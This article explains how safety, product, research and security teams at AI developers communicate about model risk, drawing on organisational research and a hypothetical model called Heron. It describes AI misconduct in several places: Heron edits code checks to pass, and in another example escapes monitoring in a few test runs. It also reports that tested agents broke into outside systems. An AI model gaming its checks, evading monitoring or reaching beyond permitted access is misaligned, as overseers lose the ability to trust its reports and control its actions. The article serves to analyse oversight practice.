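# Communication about risk between safety, product and research teams at AI developers

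## The teams and the decisions they share

Communication about risk inside an AI developer is the exchange of concerns about a model's possible harms among the teams that train, test, protect and sell it. It matters most at frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models of their time. No team there sees all of a model's risks. The people who train a model may know why it behaves oddly but not who will use it, while the people who sell it know the customers but may never read the raw test results. A decision to train, pause or release a model therefore depends on what one team tells another and how much of that information the other team receives.

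### Four simplified types

Little public evidence shows how managers at AI developers judge each team, so the types below rest partly on what the work itself demands.

A research team trains models and is responsible for their capabilities. Its staff want to know whether the new model outperforms the last one on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and whether the training run will finish within its computing budget. They trust experiments that they can repeat. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduced an account of this work in which most ideas start as small experiments and the promising ones go into a bigger run, where engineers meet unexpected faults. This routine has no obvious step for raising a concern that nobody has measured.

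A product team turns models into services and is responsible for launch dates, users and revenue. Its staff rely most on usage figures, sales, complaints and trials with a small share of customers, because these quickly show whether a change has worked. Fortune (2024) reported that hundreds of people joined OpenAI after it launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022, often from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier employees had come from AI research or safety communities.

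A safety team's main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from models. Its members can include alignment staff, who study whether a model behaves as its makers intended, misuse staff, who study what a malicious user could do with it, and evaluation staff, who write and run evaluations, or structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, described their jobs in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They listed research on how far people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, alignment evaluations, and a programme of safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

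Success in safety work is hard to measure because it often means that something did not happen. Safety staff give weight to rare failures, what a skilled attacker can get out of a model, and arguments about abilities that a model may soon have. A badly chosen target can hide harm. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings *Safety in Context* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, speaking about workplaces in general, warned that rewarding an accident-free record can discourage people from reporting accidents.

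A separate security staff protects the company's systems and data, above all the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy). They rely on access logs, outside audits and attempted break-ins by testers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet Californian and European disclosure rules, lists security controls: encryption, approval by several people for access to weights, and sandboxes (closed-off environments where a model runs with few outgoing connections).

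Real companies divide the work differently. OpenAI has both a Head of Safety Systems and a Head of Preparedness. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also trains models, mentions several teams involved in risk management but does not specify their roles, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores developers' published rules. People also move between employers. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied misalignment. Safety research can also feed into products. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, traces some of OpenAI's commercial success to projects that began as safety research, including the method of training a model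 on people's judgements of its answers.

### A model on its way to release

Suppose a company is training a model. The research team controls the training run and holds the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. To test a checkpoint, the safety team needs access to it and computing time that the research team would rather spend on training. OpenAI writes in its framework that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which allows early testing but doesn't commit OpenAI to it.

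In the sixth week, an evaluation shows that when a tester asks Heron to repair faulty code, it sometimes edits the check that would have exposed the fault. The safety team can report this, but only the research team can change the training. To get a fix, the safety team may have to restate "the model cheats" as "the model can earn full marks on this training task without solving it", so that an engineer knows where to look. Restating a concern in terms that another team understands and can act on is called translation. A person who works in or between two teams and translates for both is called a broker.

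The research team might answer that the fix can wait until the training run ends. If the safety team thinks further training will entrench the habit, it will want to stop the run. Passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it is called escalation. Whether escalation works depends on who holds the decision right, the recognised authority to make a given choice, such as halting a run or a test. A company that has never settled who holds that right has to do so during the dispute, while the run continues.

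Heron next goes to the company's own programmers, before any customer sees it. For the security team this is already a kind of release, because the model now works with internal files and tools. The security team needs the safety team to state plainly what Heron can do, because a sandbox that contains a model with no skill at finding software flaws may not contain a skilled one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI applies its framework to models that it deploys externally and "in some cases" to models that it uses internally, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight. Meanwhile, product staff begin to build on Heron and plan a launch around it, so the later the model changes, the more work they have to redo.

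Before releasing a model, the company consults its safety framework, the published rules that link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it must have. The rules set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a duty once a model reaches them. OpenAI sorts these levels into tiers. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the second tier if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It can reach the third by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help.

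The evidence alone seldom settles which tier Heron belongs in. OpenAI begins with quick evaluations that serve as proxies for the real danger. A low score can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has, so the company may add attacks by human experts and slower tests by outside evaluators. It treats the abilities found in any one test as a lower bound, since better tools may reveal more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Each of these practices can lengthen the testing, and at this point the safety team mostly needs time. The product team has a launch date and needs to know how many days the extra tests will take and whether the safeguards will block honest customers.

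The process produces several documents. Besides a safety case, these may include a system card, the report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes at release. Sociologists would call such a document a boundary object, something that several groups share but each reads in its own way. Drawing on the recommendations of an internal advisory group, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail.

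Important details can be lost before information reaches the people who decide. Suppose a tester writes that Heron escaped monitoring in three of two hundred runs, each time when it had access to a web browser. The team summarises this as "rare evasion under some conditions", and the slide for executives reads "low risk". Nobody in the final meeting learns about the browser, which is the main feature of the planned product. This is called structural secrecy, the loss of information through the division of labour and summarising, without anyone meaning to hide it.

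After release, much of the information about risk goes the other way, from product staff to safety staff. OpenAI detects possible safety incidents through channels including automated monitoring, support tickets, escalation by employees and notices from regulators or the press. Staff then judge whether the event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. A new integration or further training can also undermine the original judgement that the risk was acceptable, so a product manager who expands what Heron may do has information that the safety team needs, perhaps without knowing it. At least every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on its most capable models.

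### How the division grew at OpenAI

Most of what is publicly known about these divisions concerns OpenAI, because journalists have covered it most closely. The company began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its research grew expensive, and in 2019 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for it, as Axios recounted in *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023). In *The Saga at OpenAI*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), Hao said that some of the recruits who followed came to build products, while others trusted the non-profit board to restrain commercial work if necessary.

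The claim that Altman called the company's factions "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff also comes from Hao's reporting, but the wording is best treated as unconfirmed. Hao spoke of "factions" in the Hendrix interview and writes of a "Safety clan" in *Gods and Demons*. A faction differs from a team. Hao placed Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, in the faction that feared AI could destroy humanity, although his post was in research.

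By then, several senior people had left OpenAI over a disagreement about how seriously to take that danger, and in 2021 they announced a rival company, Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), many employees who had no direct part in the launch, including some in safety functions, did not realise it had happened. The anecdote does not show whether those employees included the people who were meant to review the release.

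Hao says the success of ChatGPT then drove the factions apart, because each took it as proof of its own view. One side looked at the 100 million users and saw how much the technology could earn. The other saw people using the tool in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and concluded that the company should slow down. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Hao told Hendrix that nobody outside knew why the board had acted, so the dismissal may not have been the result of a dispute over safety.

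### What outsiders can know

Governance documents are the best evidence of what a company has committed to, but they are much weaker evidence of who talks to whom. In the part of its framework on responsibility for risk, OpenAI names two legal entities and a board of directors, and refers readers to another document for more detail on how it governs deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave NVIDIA's framework 10% for its system of reporting risk to senior management and the board, because the reviewers found little more than a promise to keep the "correct stakeholders" informed. The score covers only what NVIDIA wrote down, and its practice could be better or worse. Post-mortems, which developers write about their own incidents, can supply times, messages and technical causes that no outsider could collect, but the company chooses what to include.

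Press reports give more detail about what happens inside the companies. Hao and Charlie Warzel interviewed ten current and former employees for their 2023 article on OpenAI, and a later New Yorker profile of Altman drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Interviews on that scale let a reporter check one person's memory against another's. They also favour people with a reason to talk, especially when the company restricts access, as OpenAI's communications staff did when they withdrew an invitation for Hao to interview employees at its headquarters (The Nation, 2025). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on leaked Slack messages, which don't depend on memory because they record what people wrote at the time, though a reader cannot tell what the leaker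 left out.

Former staff who make public statements know the work first-hand, but they are often in dispute with their old employer. Korbak and colleagues write that until their dismissal they could raise concerns openly and were encouraged to consult outside experts. A company spokesperson, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures; the three believe that OpenAI dismissed them for safety advocacy. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered their letter with an internal memo and a public statement. Such a letter is good evidence of what its signatories worked on and how they experienced working there, but it gives only one side's account of why the company acted. Confidentiality agreements prevent some others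 who might add to the record from speaking freely, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed in 2024.

There appears to be no public, systematic study of how teams inside a frontier developer communicate. The closest is *Organization Matters* (2025), which is based on interviews with red teamers, people who deliberately attack a model to find its faults, in industry and academia. Fifteen took part in the main round, for 46 minutes on average, and answered questions about their dealings with other departments before and after they had identified a risk. Such studies can show patterns that recur across workplaces, but they cannot establish what happened at OpenAI or Anthropic in a given week. Lack of access to staff does not fully explain the absence of research. The interviewees for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026)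 included at least seven current and four former research scientists from frontier companies, who spoke anonymously about whether AI will automate their own work.

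## Why the same finding means different things to different teams

Most of the theory about why teams misunderstand one another comes from research on firms that make physical products. Those firms had the same problem that AI developers now face. Each team knew something the others needed, but sharing it did not ensure that the others understood it.

Some of the difficulty starts with professional training, which teaches people which failures to look for and how many of them it takes to matter. Security engineers learn to assume that an attacker will search for the one weak point, so they count a single working attack as a failure of the whole system. Machine-learning researchers learn to distrust single results, because changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run) can move a score by several points. Product teams similarly learn to rely on usage figures,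 and safety teams learn to pay attention to rare failures. Each habit makes sense in the work where people acquired it, but the habits clash when all four groups have to act on the same number.

### Thought worlds and the production floor

Dougherty (1992), in *Interpretive Barriers to Successful Product Innovation in Large Firms*, asked why innovators often failed to connect what was technically possible with what the market wanted. She found that two shared ways of making sense of a new product got in the way. Each department had its own "thought world", roughly its common stock of knowledge and its assumptions about what matters, and differences between thought worlds kept people from combining their expertise. The firm's product routines, its settled ways of developing products, made it even harder for people to learn from each other. The successful innovators in her study overcame both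 barriers.

A department's thought world includes its assumptions about what matters as well as the information it has. Those assumptions affect which information people ask for and which they skip when it reaches them, so a longer report may not help. Routines can then make these omissions persist. Suppose an AI developer's launch checklist requires one score per type of danger and has no space to describe how the model failed. Staff will keep collecting scores even when the worrying thing about a new model is how it behaves when it neither fully succeeds nor fully fails.

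Bechky (2003), in *Sharing Meaning Across Occupational Communities*, studied engineers, technicians and assemblers on a production floor. She traced their misunderstandings to differences in language, in where each group worked, and in how each thought of the product. Bechky did not study AI developers, but similar differences likely exist there. To a security engineer, "safe" may mean that nobody can steal the weights, while to misuse staff it may mean that the model refuses dangerous requests. Evaluation staff work with the model in a test harness, a program that feeds it tasks and scores the results, while product staff see it inside a service. A research team may think of the model as a checkpoint, while a product manager thinks of the whole service, including its filters, account checks and support desk. "The model is unsafe" can then be true of the checkpoint but false of the service.

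The groups in Bechky's study got past such problems when somebody offered a solution that drew on the differences between their jobs and gave them common ground. They came away with a richer understanding of the product, which is more than one side adopting the other's words. For AI staff, the nearest equivalent may be to go through a failed run together. This is easier with a machine on a production floor, because people can walk over and look at it. A model's failure leaves a transcript, but a failure that happened in three runs out of a hundred will probably not happen again while colleagues are watching.

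### Carlile's three boundaries

Paul Carlile's work also describes when talking is enough. For *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries* (2002), he observed four departments that depended on each other to develop and manufacture a high-volume product. He described their knowledge as localised (it develops around the problems of one kind of work), embedded (it lies partly in habits and tools that are hard to describe in writing) and invested (people have a stake in it). An engineer who has spent ten years mastering a method loses something when a colleague's discovery makes it obsolete, even if the discovery is good for the firm.

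Carlile's *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004) sorts the boundaries between such groups into three types, using an engineering tool from the early stages of a vehicle's development as its example. His *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (2004) states the model compactly. It separates each group's specialised knowledge from the common knowledge that groups use to share and assess it. This common knowledge has to capture how the groups differ and where their work depends on each other. How much of it they need depends on how new the situation is.

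A syntactic boundary is the easiest to cross. The groups only need a common language, such as a price or a technical specification, to transfer information. They develop this language by trial and error, and it works as long as conditions stay stable.

When something new arrives, the old language is no longer enough and a semantic boundary appears between the two groups. Both still use the word "price", but they now have to ask what it means under the new conditions. To develop a common meaning, they need to learn about each other's work and translate between the two.

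At a pragmatic boundary, the groups also have different interests. They may understand each other well, but at least one of them would lose time, money, status, or a method that used to work if it accepted the message. Carlile's remedy is transformation, in which the groups discuss the conflict openly, examine the trade-offs, and change part of what they know or do until they share an interest.

The types are nested, so people at a pragmatic boundary still need common words and meanings. Carlile adds that success depends on how well their common knowledge can cover what is new, multiplied by their ability to use it. The multiplication is best read as a rule of thumb. A well-designed severity scale is useless to product managers who have never learned what its levels mean. If the scale has no level for the new danger, it is of little use even to skilled readers.

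Carlile says the typical failure occurs when people face a pragmatic boundary but treat it as a matter of transferring information. His example is the market for passenger jet engines, which Pratt and Whitney dominated through the 1980s. In the early 1990s General Electric began selling engines at cost, which could be more than $10 million each, and earning its money from servicing them. Airlines were flying jets for 25 or even 30 years instead of the expected 15, so there was plenty of servicing to do, but the plan worked only if the engines were easy to service. General Electric therefore changed who had the standing to question whom, giving its maintenance staff a way to work with design engineers and, in some cases, to press for changes to the design.

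Pratt and Whitney also saw that servicing mattered and bought service companies, but it did not redesign its engines or reorganise the people who designed them. According to Carlile, it found that it could make money only when it serviced General Electric's engines, and in most cases it lost money servicing its own. Carlile offers this as an illustration of the model, not a test of it. He knew which firm had won when he chose the case, and a firm can gain market share for many reasons unrelated to how its departments cooperate.

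A safety team could easily make the same error with a finding. If it sends a report and nothing changes, it might assume that the reader missed the point and send a longer one. But if the reader understood the first report and could not spare the resources to act on it, the second only takes more time to read. After a few rounds, the safety team might think its colleagues are careless and they might think it is alarmist, when nobody has discussed what the fix would require.

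### Three successes in a hundred attempts

Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, is being prepared for release. The safety team reports that "the model completed a harmful task in 3 of 100 attempts". The task was to break into a server that the team had set up for the test.

If the company has run this test on every model for a year, the sentence may need no explanation. Everyone knows that an attempt is one run of up to an hour, that a script confirms each break-in, and that three successes are too few to trigger a longer review, which takes five. This is a syntactic boundary, and a number in a spreadsheet is enough to communicate the result across it.

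But Heron, unlike earlier models, can browse the web and start over when an approach fails. One "attempt" may now contain a dozen tries, and nobody chose the limit of five with such a model in mind. The sentence no longer has an agreed meaning, so four colleagues who read it at this point could reasonably draw four different conclusions.

The safety researcher concludes that Heron can do it. Someone who wants to break in will not stop after one failure, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success in n attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 3%, that chance is 1 − 0.97^n, which reaches 50% after 23 attempts and 95% after about 100. The researcher also suspects that better tools or prompts would raise the 3%.

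The product manager notices that Heron failed 97 times and wants to know how often the problem would arise in use. Suppose the service handles ten million requests a day and one in a million asks for this kind of break-in. At a 3% success rate, those ten requests a day would produce about two successes a week, or roughly one a month if filters stop nine in ten of them. The manager may think this tolerable, or at least comparable to other risks the company accepts.

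A capabilities researcher on the team that trained Heron sees a small sample. Three successes in a hundred attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%, at the 95% confidence level. If the previous checkpoint had one success, the difference could easily be chance. The researcher may also suspect that the script counted something that wasn't a real break-in, and would like a few hundred more attempts before changing the training.

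The security engineer gives the rate little attention and asks for the three transcripts. Each may show a way into a server like the company's own. If someone can copy and rerun the commands, the attack may work every time, whatever happened in the other 97 attempts.

Each of the four has filled a gap in the sentence with the assumption normal in their own work. None has made an error, and a few facts would resolve most of the disagreement.

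| Missing fact | An answer that lowers the concern | An answer that raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Specialists spent days preparing the attempts | Testers typed the request in plain words |
| Safeguards | Filters were off, and stop all three attacks when switched on | All the planned filters were on |
| Users | A few hundred customers whom the company has checked | Anyone with an account |
| Repetition | One prompt, tried 100 times, with scattered successes | 100 prompts, tried once each, of which three work every time |

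The entry on repetition matters because the safety researcher's formula holds only if the team tried one prompt a hundred times and chance decided the outcome. If the team tried a hundred different prompts, an attacker who finds one of the three that worked doesn't need to rely on chance. The safety team almost certainly knows which it did, but it may have left the detail out because everyone on the team already knows it.

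Now suppose everyone knows that specialists were not needed, the filters were on, the service will be open to the public, and three prompts work reliably. The four colleagues agree on what the result means, but they have reached a pragmatic boundary, where either choice would leave somebody worse off. A stricter filter would block the attacks, but it would also turn away customers who test their own servers for weaknesses. Further training might remove the ability, but it would take two weeks and make Heron somewhat worse at ordinary programming.

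Under Carlile's approach, the teams would change the choice they face. The product manager might agree to launch without web browsing, if the break-ins depend on it. In return, the safety team might drop its general verdict on Heron and build a test for this one use, with a target that counts both the attacks that get through and the honest customers the filter turns away. The capabilities researcher would accept an extra test at every later checkpoint, and the security engineer would supply realistic servers to run it on. Each would then work partly to a new measure. Reaching such an agreement takes longer than sending an email, which is a reason to reserve it for findings that need it.

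### What downstream developers mean by safety

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Lin and colleagues studied how AI safety looks to people further from the research, who build software on models that others trained. They interviewed 18 of these developers for about an hour each and analysed 16 of the interviews, since two produced nothing useful. They then surveyed 86 practitioners. Finally, they sorted all 874 entries in the January 2025 AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, by the concerns that interviewees had raised.

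The interviewers did not define "AI safety" for the participants. They asked what worried people at each stage of development and steered them back if they strayed far from the researchers' view of the field. Thirteen of the 16 participants mentioned harmful, biased or inappropriate output, eight mentioned unreliable models, eight mentioned leaks of private data, and five mentioned malicious use. The researchers considered some topics out of bounds, such as a superintelligence that replaces humans. Some safety staff at frontier developers would consider that topic close to central, so two people can discuss "AI safety" at length before they notice that they mean different things.

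Survey respondents rated the importance of each concern from 1 to 5. Risks in the data for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a purpose) scored highest, at 4.56, and irresponsible or unintended use scored lowest, at 4.21. But only 66 incidents involved fine-tuning data, while 270 involved irresponsible or unintended use and 440, about half, involved unreliable models. An incident could fall under more than one heading. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse. The contrast is suggestive, but the survey scores are close, and the database mostly records what users can see, so a fault in the training data may be recorded as a bad answer.

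In the survey, 86% of respondents agreed that gaps in technical knowledge made safety work harder, and 79% said the same of interpreting safety policies. The interviews include an example of a semantic boundary. One developer had a rule against "untrusted" third-party libraries but no clear definition of the word, so the team sometimes had to decide for itself. Fourteen interviewees said they tested their models for safety, but some meant that they put a few randomly chosen questions to the model, while others combined automatic scoring with human review. A manager who reads "we tested it for safety" cannot tell which of these took place.

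Another developer, who handled sensitive customer data, took questions to the legal or compliance team: "if they say no, I just stop". Passing the question on works here even if the developer doesn't understand the reasons for the answer, provided that somebody asks the question. A third developer said that offensive output is more worrying in a service for customers than in an internal tool with known inputs, so two teams can see the same output and disagree about whether it is a problem.

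The 86% reported by Gao and colleagues does not estimate how often teams inside OpenAI or Anthropic misunderstand each other. The study measured what developers reported about themselves and did not test how anyone interpreted a safety finding. The researchers contacted 667 Hugging Face users to get 13 of their interviews, and found the other five participants through their own professional contacts. Only two of the 16 worked on systems whose failure could cause death, serious property damage or environmental harm. Most importantly, a downstream developer often has only a model's public documentation, which respondents rated among their worst problems when it was poor, while a product manager at OpenAI or Anthropic can in principle ask the person who ran the test.

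### Different vocabularies or different interests

Attributing the disagreement to differences in vocabulary may be too charitable. The product manager may understand "3 of 100" perfectly well and simply not want to postpone the launch. In that case, workshops, glossaries and brokers would waste time, or worse, let the company appear to be addressing a conflict it has already settled in favour of the launch.

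Research on ordinary firms gives the objection some support. *Sustained product innovation in large, mature organizations* (Dougherty and Hardy, 1996) examined 15 firms that averaged 96 years in age and 54,000 employees. New products failed there because innovators lacked the power to connect them with the firm's resources, processes and strategy. Dougherty and Hardy recommended that such firms rearrange their systems of power. Dougherty had described the interpretive barriers only four years earlier, so she evidently did not think that an explanation based on power ruled out one based on interpretation. Carlile does not think so either, since his pragmatic boundary is by definition a conflict of interests. The objection does succeed against anyone who uses only his idea of translation.

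The simplest way to tell the two apart in a particular dispute is to supply the missing facts. If the argument over Heron ends once everyone knows that the filters were off, it was about meaning. If it continues, each side can try to state the other's position in words that the other accepts. If they can do this and still disagree, the disagreement is not about vocabulary.

A team's mistakes can also help show whether it misunderstands a test or is influenced by its own interests. Someone who doesn't understand a test should sometimes mistake harmless results for alarming ones and sometimes do the reverse. If a team's misreadings always favour its own targets, interest is the better explanation. Uneven demands for proof are also better explained by interest. Suppose a product manager dismisses 3 successes in 100 attempts because the sample is too small, but accepted 0 in 100 for the previous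 model without comment. If the true rate were 3%, about one in twenty batches of 100 attempts would contain no successes, so someone worried about sample size should have had doubts about the clean result too. A safety team that demands more tests only after reassuring results deserves the same suspicion.

The most telling evidence would be a product manager changing their view of a finding when extra tests no longer delay the launch. This could happen if the launch slips by a month for an unrelated reason. If the manager disputed the finding before the slip and accepts it afterwards with no new evidence, they probably had not misunderstood it. An outsider would need dated messages from before and after to see this, and companies seldom release such records.

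These checks can mislead, because two people may understand each other, have nothing to gain, and still disagree about how much weight a rare disaster deserves against a small benefit to millions of users. In the test where each side restates the other's view, this difference of values would look like a conflict of interest. Training and interest are also hard to separate over a whole career, because people tend to learn what their job rewards. After ten years in which nobody asked about rare failures, a product manager may sincerely fail to follow an argument about them. Carlile's word "invested" covers both training and interest.

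The survey of downstream developers weakly suggests that gaps in knowledge are a more common obstacle than conflicting goals. 86% of respondents named gaps in knowledge as an obstacle, while 64% named the trade-off between safety and performance, the lowest share for any obstacle. The evidence is weak because these developers were describing themselves, and it is easier to tell a researcher that a subject is difficult than that safety would have made the product worse. In a live dispute, it makes sense to start with the missing facts, because finding out whether the filters were on may take one message. If the teams still disagree once they have the facts, a clearer explanation of the finding is unlikely to settle the dispute, and they can discuss what acting on it would require them to give up and which team would have to do so.

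## Documents that several teams share

Staff at an AI developer seldom watch other teams work, so they learn of most findings from documents. The four colleagues who drew different conclusions from "3 of 100 attempts" had all read the same sentence. The idea of a boundary object helps explain how teams can cooperate around a document without agreeing, and how people can approve it and discover months later that they understood it differently.

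### The museum at Berkeley

Star and Griesemer (1989) developed the idea of boundary objects in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, using the early records of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist, founded the museum in 1908, paid for its building, staff and expeditions, and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director.

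The people involved wanted different things from the museum. Grinnell hoped to show how changes in the environment drive evolution, and needed decades of detailed records of which animals lived where. Alexander wanted to record Californian wildlife before it vanished, and had little interest in the theory. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and hoped that scientists would give credibility to their conservation work. Trappers wanted money. University administrators judged the museum by the funds and prestige it brought in.

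Star and Griesemer argue that these groups could work together without reaching a consensus. The first of their two reasons is that Grinnell had strict, simple methods for preserving an animal and for recording its habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook. An amateur who knew no evolutionary theory could follow them, and a biologist could analyse the results years later. The methods specified how to do the work but not why, so people with different beliefs about evolution had no need to argue about them. However, Grinnell could not demand too much from people who were also camping in the wild and bargaining with farmers. Alexander complained that she could hardly persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull.

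The other reason was that the groups shared boundary objects. Each group could adapt such an object to its own needs, yet all of them still recognised it as the same thing. Its structure was loose when the groups used it together and became tighter when one group used it alone. Star and Griesemer found four types:

- A repository is an indexed collection, such as a library or the museum itself. People take what they need from it without negotiating over what it is for.
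- An ideal type is a description too general to fit any single case exactly. No specimen matches the idea of a species in every detail, but collectors and theorists could both use the word.
- Coincident boundaries are shared outlines with different contents. Collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while biologists filled the same outline with ecological "life zones".
- A standardised form has the same fields wherever people fill it in, like the sheet that collectors completed for each animal. The information travels well, but local details with no field of their own drop out.

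Star and Griesemer say that this list is incomplete and that their history favours the managers, because the university archived the founder's and the director's papers but not those of most collectors. The evidence that everyone cooperated well therefore comes mainly from the people in charge.

### What the term leaves out

Later researchers applied the label "boundary object" to almost anything that passed between two groups. Star (2010), in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l’origine d’un concept* (the title begins "This is not a boundary object!"), complained that most of them had kept only the idea that different groups can interpret the same thing differently. The original concept also included how work and information are arranged around the object, and how people move back and forth between a loose shared version and versions tailored to one group. She added that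 the term is not useful at every scale. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, an online discussion of the concept, suggests that attempts to engineer such objects may fail because people concentrate on the object and neglect the process that produces it.

On this stricter view, a slide that two teams read differently is a boundary object only if both teams depend on it for their work and somebody keeps the shared version consistent with the versions each team uses.

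Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, doubted that the concept of boundary objects could describe new collaborations. Forms and indexed collections work because somebody has already settled the standards behind them. Lee spent a year studying a newly formed team from several disciplines that was designing a travelling museum exhibition and had no such standards. Its members used what she calls boundary negotiating artifacts, which are often unfinished and which people use to set up, challenge or move the boundaries between their jobs. They include things people make to organise their own thoughts, propose an idea, align different kinds of knowledge or set principles for working together, and things one group borrows from another for an unexpected purpose. Lee does not draw a sharp line between these and boundary objects, but she expects to find more boundary objects in routine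 work and more negotiating artifacts in new work.

Lee also cites studies in which a supposed boundary object did not work for its readers. In Bechky's fieldwork at a semiconductor equipment maker, assemblers found the engineers' drawings too abstract, though the engineers, who knew the background, thought them clear. Subrahmanian and colleagues (2003) found that shared objects stopped working when the organisation around them changed. AI developers are open to both problems because they write about systems that are new to everyone, under rules they keep revising.

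### Five documents behind a release

Suppose Heron's developer produces five documents before releasing the model. The table shows who would probably write each one and what each team would look for in it. The entries are inferences from the teams' responsibilities, since no public study has tracked who reads such documents inside a frontier developer.

| Document | Likely authors | Safety team | Research team | Product team | Security staff |
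|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report | Evaluation staff | The worst that the model can do | A fault to reproduce and train away | How often customers will meet the problem | Transcripts of attacks that worked |
| Capability threshold | Safety and policy staff | A duty that begins at a set level | A level to watch for during training | A possible delay or restriction | When stronger protection must be ready |
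| System card | Safety staff, with material from other teams | A public record of tests and faults | A comparison with earlier models | Limits to explain to customers | Details that could help an attacker |
| Launch checklist | Product staff | Confirmation that the tests took place | Jobs to finish before handing over the model | Permission to go ahead | Confirmation that access controls are on |
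| Safety case | Safety staff | An argument whose weak points need work | Assumptions that further training could break | The uses that the argument covers | The protections that the argument relies on |

#### Evaluation reports and leaky abstractions

The transcripts and scores behind an evaluation report are a repository. The security engineer can take three transcripts and the capabilities researcher can take the counts, and neither has to ask what the other is using them for. The report is closer to a standardised form, and the main danger is that it has no field for something important. Heron's report left out effort, safeguards, users and repetition. The safety team could add those four fields, but the next model may fail in a way that needs a fifth. Grinnell could design a good form because he knew which facts his theory required, whereas people testing a new model are partly trying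 to find out which facts they need to record.

Software firms usually let designers specify what users will see while engineers build it, and each side gives the other a simple summary, or abstraction, that leaves out the details of its work. In *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) analysed 280 published design guidelines for AI products and interviewed 21 professionals at 14 organisations, including designers, engineers, data scientists and managers. They found that leaving out these details made collaboration harder. For example, to design a to-do list that picks out tasks from a user's email, a designer has to think about which emails the model learns from and what the screen should show when the model is unsure.

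The successful teams delayed committing to a solution and shared what Subramonyam and colleagues call leaky abstractions, improvised summaries that kept some low-level detail. The interviews predate ChatGPT and rely on practitioners' accounts of their own work, so they describe past practice without measuring its effect.

An evaluation report could expose underlying details in the same way. The safety team might attach one full transcript to the score, along with the filter settings and the tester's instructions. These would have answered two, perhaps three, of the four questions about Heron. But a product manager who receives all hundred transcripts will probably not read any of them.

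#### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is most like the maps of California, which share an outline but show different things inside it. Every team uses the same threshold, but security staff use it to plan stronger protection and product staff use it to plan a restricted launch. They can do much of this work separately, as long as the threshold doesn't change.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, traces the policies that set risk thresholds to an idea METR introduced in 2023. The first pilot followed that September, and METR later counted twelve such policies. Developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, so the same threshold has to apply at each of these stages.

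A shared document may also have to serve several governments. In its governance framework, OpenAI uses "systemic" risks to mean both the catastrophic risks in California's law on frontier AI and the systemic risks in the EU's AI Act. Its staff can then follow one process, while officials in each jurisdiction read the word as their own legal term. The word is loose in common use and strict in each jurisdiction, which is very close to Star and Griesemer's definition of a boundary object. Using one word for both could cause trouble if an incident met one legal definition but not the other.

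OpenAI has also divided its documents by audience. In a post on 28 May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, including internal practices that go beyond the law, and that the governance framework applies the relevant parts publicly (OpenAI, 2026). Each document can suit its readers better, but someone has to keep the two consistent.

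A threshold can fail because its wording is vague. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the "High" threshold for cyberattacks refers to "reasonably hardened" targets. Safety and product teams can both accept that phrase while no model is close to the threshold, then discover when a test result comes in that they had different targets in mind.

A shared document can also fail because a model does something that its rules did not anticipate. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules and tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. eWeek also wrote, in its own words rather than the company's, that OpenAI had admitted its rulebook was outdated. The model had not yet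 reached any customer, so anyone who understood the threshold as a condition for release would have been looking for the risk at release rather than during internal testing.

#### System cards and the public

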